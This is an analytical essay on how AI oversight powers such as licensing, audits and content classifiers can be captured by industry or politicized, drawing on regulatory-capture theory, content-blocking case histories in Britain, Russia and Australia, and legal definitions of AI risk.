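# Designing AI oversight powers that resist capture and politicized enforcement

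## Oversight powers and the ways they are misused

An AI oversight power is the legal or practical authority to test, license, audit, block, filter or penalize an AI system or the company that develops it. Governments hold most of these powers. Private auditors and industry bodies hold others, and developers run automated filters on their own products, sometimes because the law requires it. The usual justification is preventing harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the harms into six groups, ranging from disinformation and biased automated decisions to security threats. It counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law.

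An office that can keep a dangerous AI system off the market can also block a system because a rival or critic made it. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for more than half a century in railways, airlines, banking and drug approval, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it in AI comes from their work.

### The powers

Six kinds of power come up again and again in AI policy.

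- Pre-release testing lets an agency examine a model before the public can use it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US Commerce Department's testing center, now known as CAISI, access to new models before and after release.
- Licensing and blocking let an agency decide whether a system may operate at all. China requires companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT disappeared from the country for about four weeks.
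- Incident reporting obliges developers to tell the government when something goes wrong. A California law of 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office.
- Audits bring in an outsider to check a system against a standard. New York City requires a bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool.
- Purchasing conditions set terms for selling to the state, as in the July 2025 order by President Trump against "woke AI" in federal agencies.
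- Content classifiers are programs that score text, images or requests against a list of forbidden categories and trigger an action, such as refusing to answer. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 with classifiers meant to block help with biological and chemical weapons.

These powers differ in how much they let the holder do. Tests and incident reports produce information that someone still has to act on, while licensing gives the holder a veto. A purchasing condition can reshape a company's whole product if the company does not want to maintain a separate version for the state, though the condition looks mild because nobody has a right to a government contract. Classifiers operate on every request with no official present, so a small edit to the list of categories changes what everyone can ask.

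### Five kinds of misuse, in one invented dispute

Suppose a country requires any company that trains a very large model to get a licence from a Model Safety Office. The Office may refuse if the model would materially help someone make a biological weapon. It rejects an application from a small developer called Larch. Meridian, the market leader, got its licence in a month.

Larch may have built a dangerous model, or the refusal may be a case of industry capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. In that case, the file would show that Meridian's engineers drafted the test protocol, that the protocol requires equipment only Meridian owns, and that the Office's own scientists had recommended a cheaper test that detects the same dangers.

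Political capture means that officeholders take control of a regulator to serve their own interests or party. Here the president has dismissed the head of the Office and installed a campaign treasurer, and licences now go to firms that promise data centers in districts the party needs to win. Politicized enforcement means applying a rule more harshly or leniently because of the target's politics or speech, and it can happen without any change in the regulator's leadership. Larch's application lacked a signature. The Office let four other applicants fix the same mistake but not Larch, whose founder had spent the spring attacking the minister in the press.

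Mission creep is the use of a power for purposes beyond the one that justified it. For example, the Office might offer Larch a licence only if Larch gives the tax authority its users' chat logs, which have nothing to do with biological weapons. Viewpoint control is the use of a power to suppress or require particular opinions. The Office would be doing this if it withheld approval only until the model stopped telling users that last year's referendum was unfair.

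From outside, all of these look the same, because each produces a refusal letter that cites safety. Someone can detect politicized enforcement only by comparing Larch's file with the other four, and industry capture only by learning who wrote the protocol. The misuses also combine, because a loyalist at the top can easily order selective refusals. Leniency can be a misuse too. If Meridian's model is the dangerous one, the Office misused its power by granting the licence.

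### Why industries win: Stigler's argument

The standard account of industry capture goes back to the economist George Stigler. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. (As Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture.")

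Only the state may lawfully coerce, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hobble substitutes for its product, or fix prices. An industry with political power will usually prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices when $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry as much. Refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. Likewise, the board that regulated US airlines had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. A licence to release an AI model is the same kind of entry control.

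Voters tolerate rules that favor an industry because the costs are spread across many people while the benefits go to a few companies. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $2 and brings four companies $50 million each. Few people would spend an afternoon studying the rule to save $2, but each company would spend millions to keep it. Elections correct this poorly, because voters choose a representative for many issues at once and can't vote separately on one, such as oil quotas. Stigler argued that a politician who turns down ten industries will face ten industries working to elect someone more obliging. Parties need votes and money, and a small, well-organized group can supply both.

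Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads hauled over long distances, since trucks hardly competed on those routes. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for half of the variation among states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began licensing occupations such as barbers and architects, gave results that Stigler called not robust. Together, the two tests are thin support for a claim about regulation "as a rule", and a fiftieth-anniversary retrospective in the online magazine ProMarket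 puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Stigler's model assumes that voters are poorly informed. Later writers added that regulators are too, which matters more in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes two gaps in what regulators know. Agencies struggle to hire and keep people who understand current systems, and even good specialists do not know how firms tune and deploy their products, since that knowledge stays inside the firms. So officials ask the companies, which recommend rules that resemble what they already do. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to courts and general law. That conclusion does not necessarily follow, since courts also depend on the parties for technical facts.

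Groups other than AI developers also have a motive to influence oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to the professions and sectors whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, health care, universities and media companies. A central AI regulator would hear from all of them, and some would want it to be strict for reasons unrelated to safety.

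### Capture by degrees, and what counts as proof

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss accept that capture is real but think people diagnose it too readily. Stigler had advised readers to infer a law's purpose from its effects by looking at who gains. But every regulation moves money around, so someone always gains. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) ask for three things before anyone calls a policy captured: an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's, and intentional action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Motive alone is not enough. The older literature often cites an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because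 it would come to share the railroads' view. This letter does not meet the standard either, because it is a prediction and not evidence of what the Commission did.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests make a regulation worse than it should be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced outright. In the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common, an informed guess that the volume's case studies only partly support.

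Firms can capture regulation to strengthen it or to weaken it, and the difference matters for AI. Stigler described industries that wanted regulation to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss think the more plausible cases in recent decades are of "corrosive capture," in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. If they are right, deregulation is a poor general cure for capture, since it may be what the capturing firms wanted.

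Carpenter and Moss concede that the three-part standard will miss some real capture, because companies seldom document their intentions. The first requirement is also hard to meet. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring the public interest against the statutes. That works when an agency departs from its statute, but not when an industry wrote the statute. It also offers little for AI, where many governments have no statute yet. The standard is best kept for accusing an existing regulator of capture, because someone designing a new power has to guard against capture before there is any evidence of it.

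### What is known about AI companies' influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with AI policy experts, held in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were American, and they included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

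| Channel | Sessions (of 17) | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies frame the debate as a race with China, or pull it into technical detail where officials cannot argue back |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | University researchers depend on company money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about training data and publicize flattering uses |
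| Status | 7 | Officials defer to "builders" and enjoy the company of famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Most of the experts feared that influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. These answers fit corrosive capture much better than Stigler's version of capture. Most of the experts also did not believe US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

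The numbers measure how many experts named a channel, not how much it changed any policy. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a prepared table prompts them to recognize what is on it. The most important limitation is that no government in the study's scope was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the interviews provide little evidence about the stage at which a licensing office deals with an applicant.

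*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate influence and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common were stories that cast regulation as red tape, followed by companies breaking or stretching existing law. The second group does not fit neatly under capture, since a firm can violate a privacy law without influencing the regulator. The articles also come from periods of heavy lobbying, so they would naturally report more of it than usual.

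*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a less visible form of industry influence over regulators. Companies point to safety evaluations as proof of good faith while calling the science of evaluation too young to support binding rules, which steers officials toward voluntary standards. The paper does not claim that the evaluations are ineffective, and a useful evaluation can still serve as a political argument.

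The most recent study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal requests and proposals concerning AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as much research. Businesses should have cited more sources than this if they were swamping regulators with technical material, as is commonly suspected, so the results give little support to the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. However, the study did not cover what happens in meetings, and citation counts miss unpublished data, which companies have and others lack.

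### The insulation dilemma

A familiar remedy for political capture is to make the regulator independent of politicians. A legislature can give the regulator's leaders fixed terms, their own budget, and for-cause protection, which means they can be dismissed only for stated misconduct and not for policy disagreement. These protections would have made it harder for the president in the invented dispute to install the campaign treasurer.

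But elections are also how the public corrects a regulator that has gone wrong, and insulation weakens that control. The industry's influence remains, since its staff meet the regulator's staff every week. Carpenter and Moss suggest that when rules corrode inside an agency, the cause in many cases is the agency's greater independence from the legislature, though they offer this as plausible and do not measure it.

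Stigler's model gives a reason to doubt that the trade-off is so simple. If parties sell regulation for votes and money, industry can influence a regulator through politicians, and insulating the regulator also blocks that route. How much a country loses by insulating its regulator therefore depends on whom its politicians answer to and on who else is watching the agency.

### The opponent's-hands test

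Before creating an oversight power, its supporters can help guard against politicized enforcement by imagining the power in the hands of the official they would trust least and listing what that official could legally do with it. James Madison raised the same concern in 1787, when he warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm."

The test shows that a hostile director of the Model Safety Office could let Larch's application sit until the company ran out of money, because the law sets no deadline. The director could not lawfully refuse a licence over the referendum, because the law mentions only biological weapons. If it had said "harm to society" instead, the director could have tried to refuse on that ground.

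The test does not cover an official who ignores the law. Protection then depends on who can step in and how fast. Every police force and tax office would fail the test if it were applied without a comparison, so it is better for choosing between two drafts than for deciding whether to have a power at all. It also misses industry capture, where the damage often comes from a power that nobody uses. To check for capture, supporters can ask how the power would work if the largest licensee had written the rules.

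Under a similar rule in US constitutional law, the First Amendment forbids the government to restrict private speech because officials dislike the opinion it expresses, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination. Courts have sometimes allowed bans on all political advertising in city buses, which restrict speech by subject, but they would almost never allow a ban only on advertisements that criticize the mayor. The rule does not bind private companies or apply when the government speaks for itself. Free-speech limits already affect AI laws. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because their breadth could chill parody and satire. In Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects even ideas that offend or shock, but it permits restrictions that have a basis in law, pursue one of a list of aims such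 as public safety or the rights of others, and are necessary in a democratic society. Judges weigh whether a restriction is proportionate, and they can uphold one that targets a particular opinion. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, and the European Court of Human Rights has rejected challenges from people convicted of it. A law ordering chatbots to filter out Holocaust denial could therefore survive in Germany, but a US court would almost certainly strike it down.

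## How content-blocking systems spread beyond their first purpose

A filter that blocks one kind of content can block another with little extra work. Most of the documented cases concern websites and social media, which companies and governments were filtering nearly twenty years before ChatGPT. These systems usually rely on a blocklist, which is a list of web addresses or of digital fingerprints (hashes) that identify known images and videos. A blocklist catches only what someone has put on it, while an AI classifier also judges material nobody has seen before. With either one, someone can change the definition of what is forbidden without changing the machinery that enforces it.

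Content-blocking systems have spread beyond their first purpose in three ways. Courts and legislatures have used existing systems for new purposes, administrators have widened the categories on blocklists, and governments have copied foreign laws but left out their limits.

### Courts and legislatures reuse the machinery

BT, Britain's largest internet provider, introduced a filter called Cleanfeed in 2004 to keep its customers from reaching images of child sexual abuse. The list of blocked addresses came from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), an industry-funded charity whose analysts assess reports from the public. No statute required BT to block them. *Internet blocking law and governance in the United Kingdom* (McIntyre, 2014) describes how government pressure gave the task to a private body without any express basis in legislation.

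Cleanfeed works in two stages, as the researcher Richard Clayton explained on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. BT's routers first divert any traffic headed for a server that hosts a listed page. A second machine then checks which page the customer requested and blocks it if it is listed. The design is cheap to run because most traffic never reaches the second machine.

Critics warned from the start that copyright owners would also want to use BT's filter. In 2004, a BT director replied that BT "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to widen the filter grew too great, and that copyright owners were unlikely to choose BT as a defendant. Both predictions proved wrong, as McIntyre (2011) recounts in *Newzbin2*.

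In 2010 six Hollywood studios won a copyright case against Newzbin, a website that helped its members find pirated films. The site closed, but unknown operators soon opened a near-copy, Newzbin2, at the same address from offshore. The studios could not find the operators to sue them, so they asked the High Court to make the internet provider BT block the site. They relied on section 97A of the copyright statute, which lets a court issue orders against a provider that knows someone is using its service to infringe copyright.

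Mr Justice Arnold granted the blocking order against BT on 28 July 2011. BT could hardly argue that blocking was unclear or too difficult because, as the judge noted, it only had to apply "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose." A film industry representative said the studios had picked BT because it was the largest provider and "already has the technology in place." SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reproduces the draft order, which named Cleanfeed as a sufficient way to comply.

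The final terms, settled that October, also limited BT's ability to keep its promise to cancel Cleanfeed. According to Casemine's summary of *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation & Ors v. British Telecommunications Plc*, BT needed the studios' written consent or the court's permission to suspend the filter, even temporarily. The first outsider to win a court order had thus removed BT's only safeguard against mission creep, its freedom to switch the filter off.

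McIntyre thinks the extension was inevitable once Cleanfeed had proved that blocking worked. That may be too strong, because section 97A existed independently of the filter and a court might have ordered BT to build one. But the low cost and proven feasibility of blocking were among the judge's reasons for finding the order acceptable. Days after the ruling, the government dropped its own plan for a statutory scheme for blocking pirate sites because the communications regulator doubted it would work, but the courts went ahead with blocking under the older law.

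By the time of the High Court's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014), the main providers had stopped opposing applications under section 97A, and judges were granting most of them without a hearing. In that case, the owner of the Cartier and Montblanc brands wanted providers to block six sites selling counterfeit goods. Parliament had not passed an equivalent of section 97A for trade marks, so Arnold relied on the courts' general power to grant injunctions.

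Two safeguards arrived with this extension or after it. Open Rights Group, a British campaign group that intervened in the case, reports in *Victory on Supreme Court web blocking judgement* that the court agreed to make blocking orders expire after two years. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that trade mark owners must repay providers the reasonable cost of blocking. Until then, a rights holder could ask for a block and pay little beyond the legal fees. Blocks also need upkeep, because domains change hands. Providers were by then administering about 2,500 blocked domains, and Open Rights Group's *Internet Regulation Part I* (2020) reported that 38% of copyright blocks were in error. The group campaigns against this kind of blocking, but defenders of the system do not seem to have published their own count.

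The British extension was mission creep, but it was far from political censorship. Judges published their reasons, and each order named its targets. Russia reused its own blocking system without either protection.

In July 2012 the Russian parliament created a national register of web pages that every provider had to block. It covered child sexual abuse images, material promoting drugs, and descriptions of suicide methods. The Russian-language Wikipedia shut down for a day in protest, and deputies amended the bill and passed it the next day. The law provided for a self-regulating body of internet users to supervise the register, but nobody set one up, and the state telecoms regulator, Roskomnadzor, maintained it.

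In December 2013 parliament amended the same information law to let the Prosecutor General ask Roskomnadzor, without a judge's approval, to block sites that called for mass disorder, extremist activity or unauthorised gatherings. On 13 March 2014 the Prosecutor General asked it to block three outlets critical of the government: grani.ru, the *Daily Newspaper* at ej.ru, and a site founded by the opposition politician Garry Kasparov. Roskomnadzor blocked all three the next day. Prosecutors objected that ej.ru's articles treated illegal protests as acceptable, which they considered "essentially a call for participation".

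As a safeguard, the amended law required Roskomnadzor's notices to identify the offending pages and allowed a site to return once it removed them. But the notices gave only the sites' domain names, so the owners did not know what to remove. Kasparov guessed, replaced one picture and asked for access to be restored, but got no answer. The Russian government later argued that the site still contained prohibited material. Moscow courts upheld the blocks on the ground that a competent prosecutor had assessed the sites, treating the prosecutor's opinion as proof that it was correct.

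The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the website owners in *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020). It compared blocking a whole website to banning a newspaper or television station, and criticized the law for letting officials block sites without prior independent approval or any assessment of the side effects. Inforrm's *Case Law, Strasbourg, Four Russian cases on internet blocking* (2020) describes such a side effect in one of three companion cases. Officials who wanted to block a collection of cannabis-themed folk tales blocked its numerical internet address, which also blocked an unrelated site at the same address.

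The rulings came six years after the blocks and did not change Russian practice. By then parliament had added new grounds for blocking without a court order, including "blatant disrespect" for the state and news that officials considered unreliable (both in March 2019). In March 2022 Russia stopped being a member of the Council of Europe, the court's parent body.

Local courts in Russia were already ordering providers to block extremist material before the child-protection law, so the law did not give officials the idea of political blocking. It gave them a central blocklist that providers nationwide had to enforce. The 2013 amendment then let officials order blocks without a judge's approval, which did more damage than the reuse of the child-protection system. In Britain, the studios had to persuade an independent judge to get a block.

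### Administrators widen the categories

Some blocklists grow without a new law or court order because the people who run them work from a broad definition. Australia's communications regulator kept a secret list of foreign web pages containing "prohibited content" and gave it to makers of optional family filters. In 2008 the government was planning to make every internet provider block such material, and defended the plan mainly as a measure against child abuse images.

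In March 2009, WikiLeaks published a list of about 2,400 addresses that it said was the regulator's. The regulator said its own list had 1,061. The responsible minister, Stephen Conroy, denied that the two lists were the same but acknowledged some overlap. Newspapers found that about half of the leaked addresses had nothing to do with child abuse. These included poker sites, ordinary pornography, pages on euthanasia, and the website of a Queensland dentist, where hackers had once inserted pornographic links.

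Most of these entries fell within the law as written. The statutory category had always covered much more than child abuse images, and only the public justification was narrow. Because the list was secret, voters could not compare the category with the justification until someone leaked the list. Support for the plan then gradually declined, and the government abandoned it in November 2012.

As a substitute, ministers had providers block a much shorter list of the worst child abuse sites, maintained by Interpol. The legal basis was section 313 of the telecommunications law, a general duty to help agencies enforce the law. This power was broader than the one first proposed, and within months the financial regulator used it against an investment fraud site. The regulator specified a shared internet address, which also cut off about 1,200 other sites, including that of the Melbourne Free University,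 a volunteer education group.

The technology industry also has a shared blocklist. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed in 2016 to pool hashes of terrorist images and videos, and in 2017 they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism to run the database. When one member adds the hash of a video, the others can automatically find copies on their own services. The database first covered propaganda linked to the Islamic State and similar groups. After a gunman livestreamed attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, the forum widened it to other violent extremist content. The forum later decided to add attackers' manifestos, and no legislature voted on either change.

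The main case against the database comes from the legal scholar evelyn douek, whose *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) argues that platforms acting together can set the limits of public debate with as little accountability as a monopoly. Ordinarily, someone whose video one platform wrongly removes can post it on another. A shared hash prevents this by spreading the error to other platforms. In a 2021 presentation, douek pointed out that 72% of the database fell under "glorification" of terrorism, a category with no clear definition. Outsiders could not see the contents, and users had no remedy for mistakes. Governments added to the pressure with police units that refer posts to platforms and EU rules that make joining effectively mandatory. Removals rest on each company's terms of service, so they apply worldwide, even where the material is legal.

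Douek does not oppose cooperation altogether but wants it improved, and there is a practical case for the database. Facebook reported that it removed 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first 24 hours, and moderators without hashes would have been far too slow to do this. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* credits the forum's emergency procedure with limiting the spread of livestreams and manifestos. The vaguest category was also the largest, at 72%, but only people with access to the database could find out how many of those items were wrongly listed. The widening of the database's scope is well documented, while its misuse against legitimate speech remains a reasonable suspicion.

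Facebook's handling of COVID-19 shows how fast a category of banned content can expand inside one company. Early in the pandemic, Facebook removed false claims that could lead to imminent physical harm, such as fake cures. On 8 February 2021, after consulting health bodies including the World Health Organization, it published a longer list of claims it would remove, including the claim that the virus was man-made. Believing this posed little risk of imminent physical harm, so the original reason for removal hardly applied. The origin of the virus was also an open scientific question.

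On 14 May eighteen scientists published a letter in *Science* calling for a proper investigation of both natural and laboratory origins. On 26 May President Biden gave US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the question. Facebook announced the same day that it would stop removing the claim, ending a ban that had lasted three and a half months. It cited the continuing investigations and the advice of health experts. The reversal was possible because Facebook had published the rule, so critics could see exactly what it forbade, and because scientists and officials outside the company were free to keep arguing. We can learn little from this reversal about cases where the authorities that the platform consults do not change their minds.

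### Other governments copy the law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took effect in 2017. Holznagel (2023), a judge who helped draft it at the justice ministry, traces it in *The Free Speech Recession Hits Home* to public debate about hateful content online. The law created no new speech offences. It required social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany to remove, within 24 hours of a complaint, posts that manifestly violated certain existing criminal provisions. Companies that systematically failed to do so faced fines of up to €50 million. Opponents expected companies to delete lawful posts to be safe.

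They also expected imitators. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019) counted 13 countries with measures similar to Germany's. Less than a year later, a sequel by Mchangama and Alkiviadou (2020) raised the total to 25. Justitia, a Danish think tank that campaigns for free speech, published both reports. The copying governments adopted Germany's deadlines and fines but replaced its list of defined crimes with vaguer categories. Justitia's project The Future of Free Speech points out that officials can stretch categories such as "defamation of religions" and "anti-government propaganda" to cover dissent.

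The totals include proposals as well as laws in force, and democracies as well as dictatorships. France was on the first list because of a bill with a 24-hour deadline, but the French Constitutional Council struck down that part in June 2020, before it could take effect. Some of the 25 countries counted as having similar texts may therefore be places where the text never silenced anyone.

It is harder to establish whether NetzDG caused the copies, because Russia and Turkey were already blocking websites before the German parliament passed it in 2017. Russia blocked three opposition outlets in 2014 and built its 2019 rules on its own 2013 procedure. Turkey cut off YouTube for more than two years from 2008 and blocked Wikipedia in April 2017. According to a press article quoted by The Future of Free Speech, Turkey's later law lets the state slow a social network until nobody can use it, a sanction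 that NetzDG does not contain.

According to the same article, many of these governments cited the German law as a justification. This is good evidence that they used the law as cover, but weak evidence that it caused them to adopt similar rules. Showing causation would require finding governments that had no such plans before 2017, or comparing those that cited Germany with similar ones that did not. The two reports make no such comparison. Even *The Digital Berlin Wall*, The Future of Free Speech's press summary of the second count, describes the copying as a way to "provide cover and legitimacy" for censorship. A causal influence is most plausible in France, where the German deadline reappeared almost unchanged and a constitutional court was able to stop it.

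A government that wants to censor can still benefit from citing a democracy's example. Germany adopted a 24-hour removal rule itself, so its diplomats are poorly placed to object to one abroad, and critics in the other country can no longer argue that no democracy does such things. The same would be true of AI. China already requires chatbots to respect political limits and needs no foreign precedent, but it could cite one if a democracy ordered similar filters.

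### Systems that kept to their purpose

The IWF's blocklist, which supplied Cleanfeed, still covers only child sexual abuse after more than twenty years. The charity's other work once had a wider remit, which narrowed over time. It took reports of racist incitement until 2011, when the police set up their own website, and of criminally obscene adult material until 2017. While it handled adult material, the Internet Watch Foundation (2013) explained, it only sent removal notices for content hosted in Britain and had no role in blocking it.

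One reason is that child abuse images are an unusually clear category. Ken Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor for England and Wales, reviewed the Internet Watch Foundation at the charity's own request. In *A Human Rights Audit of the Internet Watch Foundation*, he advised it to drop adult pornography because identifying the illegal kind takes complex legal reasoning, whereas child abuse images are usually easy to recognize. He also recommended a retired judge as the final level of appeal and independent inspections at least every two years. He thought it unreasonable to complain that the list is secret, because publishing it would give offenders a directory. On this view, outside inspectors have to provide the scrutiny that the public cannot, and Australia's list had no visible check of this kind.

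Other incentives probably helped. Companies join the IWF voluntarily and pay for it, and they would have reason to leave if its list started to embarrass them. The IWF also had an early public failure to learn from. In December 2008 it listed a Wikipedia page that showed the cover of a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, which had a photograph of a naked girl on it. Filters sent British visitors to Wikipedia through a few shared addresses, so the site could no longer tell them apart, and many people could not edit it. The IWF withdrew the listing within days.

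Open Rights Group is a critic of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), but its *Informal Censorship* credits the charity with choosing to keep its remit narrow. It also reports "apparent mission creep" as the charity sought or accepted new duties, and appeal findings that nobody outside can read. The growth has mostly been in reach and method. Since 2014 analysts have searched for images themselves instead of waiting for reports. According to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, the blocklist held 6,923 addresses on an average day in 2025 and 260,699 different ones over the year, and a separate list of hashes had more than 3.2 million entries. Another list covers drawings and computer-generated images, which are illegal in Britain but not in many other countries. The charity also campaigns for wider detection, including in the EU, where a temporary law has let companies scan private messages.

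In Newzbin2, the IWF's restraint over its own list could not prevent blocking from spreading to film sites, because the studios obtained a second list for the same blocking system instead of adding to the IWF's. Keeping a filter to its original purpose requires constraining whoever operates the system as well as whoever maintains the list.

New Zealand's government has run a voluntary filter for child abuse sites since 2010. After the Christchurch mosque attacks, ministers proposed a legal basis for filtering violent extremist content as well. Most parties opposed the proposal, and parliament dropped those clauses before passing the rest of the bill in 2021.

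In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove such images and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation.

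Critics feared that people might use removal requests against lawful images they dislike. Platforms have little reason to refuse, because a platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable even if the image turns out to be legal, according to a summary in the National Law Review. President Trump added to this worry in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself because nobody was treated worse online. Critics also feared abuse by the FTC, which enforces the law. Feiner (2026), in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, wrote that the law could be a gift to government censors. Every large platform will miss some deadlines, and a thousand missed requests could cost about $53 million, so the FTC could choose which company to punish.

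In the first weeks of Take It Down Act enforcement, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints, and Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect* (2026) reports that the agency sent warning letters. The FTC's guidance, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), tells platforms to make it easy for people to track their requests, for example by giving each request a report number. These numbers would also help outsiders check whether platforms treat requests alike. None of these accounts describes an action against a platform over its politics, but they cover only the first weeks, and the likelier abuse would not appear in them. If a platform deletes a lawful satirical image to avoid a fine, there is no FTC case to report, and the person who posted it may never learn why it was removed.

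### How cases get into the record

Almost everything known about mission creep in blocking comes from people who were looking for it. Campaigners intervened in the British cases, and Justitia counted copies of the German law because it considered the law dangerous. People have little reason to write reports about a system that keeps to its original purpose for twenty years. The IWF is an exception because a major critic examined it, and its restraint is well known partly because its earlier failures had made it notorious. Several other European countries have run child abuse filters since the mid-2000s, and most receive far less attention than Russia's.

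A collection of scandals can show that a filter can be extended beyond its first purpose and which step made that possible, but not how often filters go wrong. The evidence of how filters were extended is strong because, in Britain and Russia, it comes from court judgments that set out who asked for what and when.

Known cases can also understate misuse, because secret lists hide misuse as well as restraint. Australia's list would look like a success if nobody had leaked it. The blocks in Russia came to light because the owners of well-known sites noticed and went to court. An obscure blogger whose posts are in a shared hash database has no court judgment to appeal and may not know the database exists.

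Most published studies start with a case of abuse and work backwards. A fairer estimate of how often filters expand would take every filter that a group of countries set up in a given period and compare the categories it blocked on the first day with those it blocked ten years later, whether or not anyone had complained.

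## How the legal definition of risk limits or invites viewpoint control

Some filters, like Australia's, expanded because the law defined their purpose loosely from the start. An AI law's purpose can be just as loose or much narrower, depending on how the law defines risk.

An official who wants to punish a chatbot's opinions needs a legal ground. If the definition of risk provides one, the company can only argue in court about degree. Otherwise the official has to break the law openly, which a court can stop more easily. The wording therefore determines most of what officials can later do with a power, though they may still ignore the law or find another statute, as the film studios did with section 97A.

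### Four definitions

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, has the tightest wording of the four. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" by a result and a cause, and a risk has to satisfy both. The result is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The cause is a model that does one of three things:

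- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that anyone can find in similar form outside an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and does not count a fall in share prices as property damage.

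The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers that arise specifically from the advanced capabilities of the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". The last phrase is close to the "harm to society" wording that failed the opponent's-hands test.

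A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, explains what this means for companies. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, notes that signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

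Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter on the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, gives examples, including risks to democratic processes, risks to freedom of expression, and risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content".

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks their services create at least once a year. Another article requires them to reduce those risks. The risks include illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, public health, the protection of minors, people's well-being, and "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security". The Act does not define civic discourse. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

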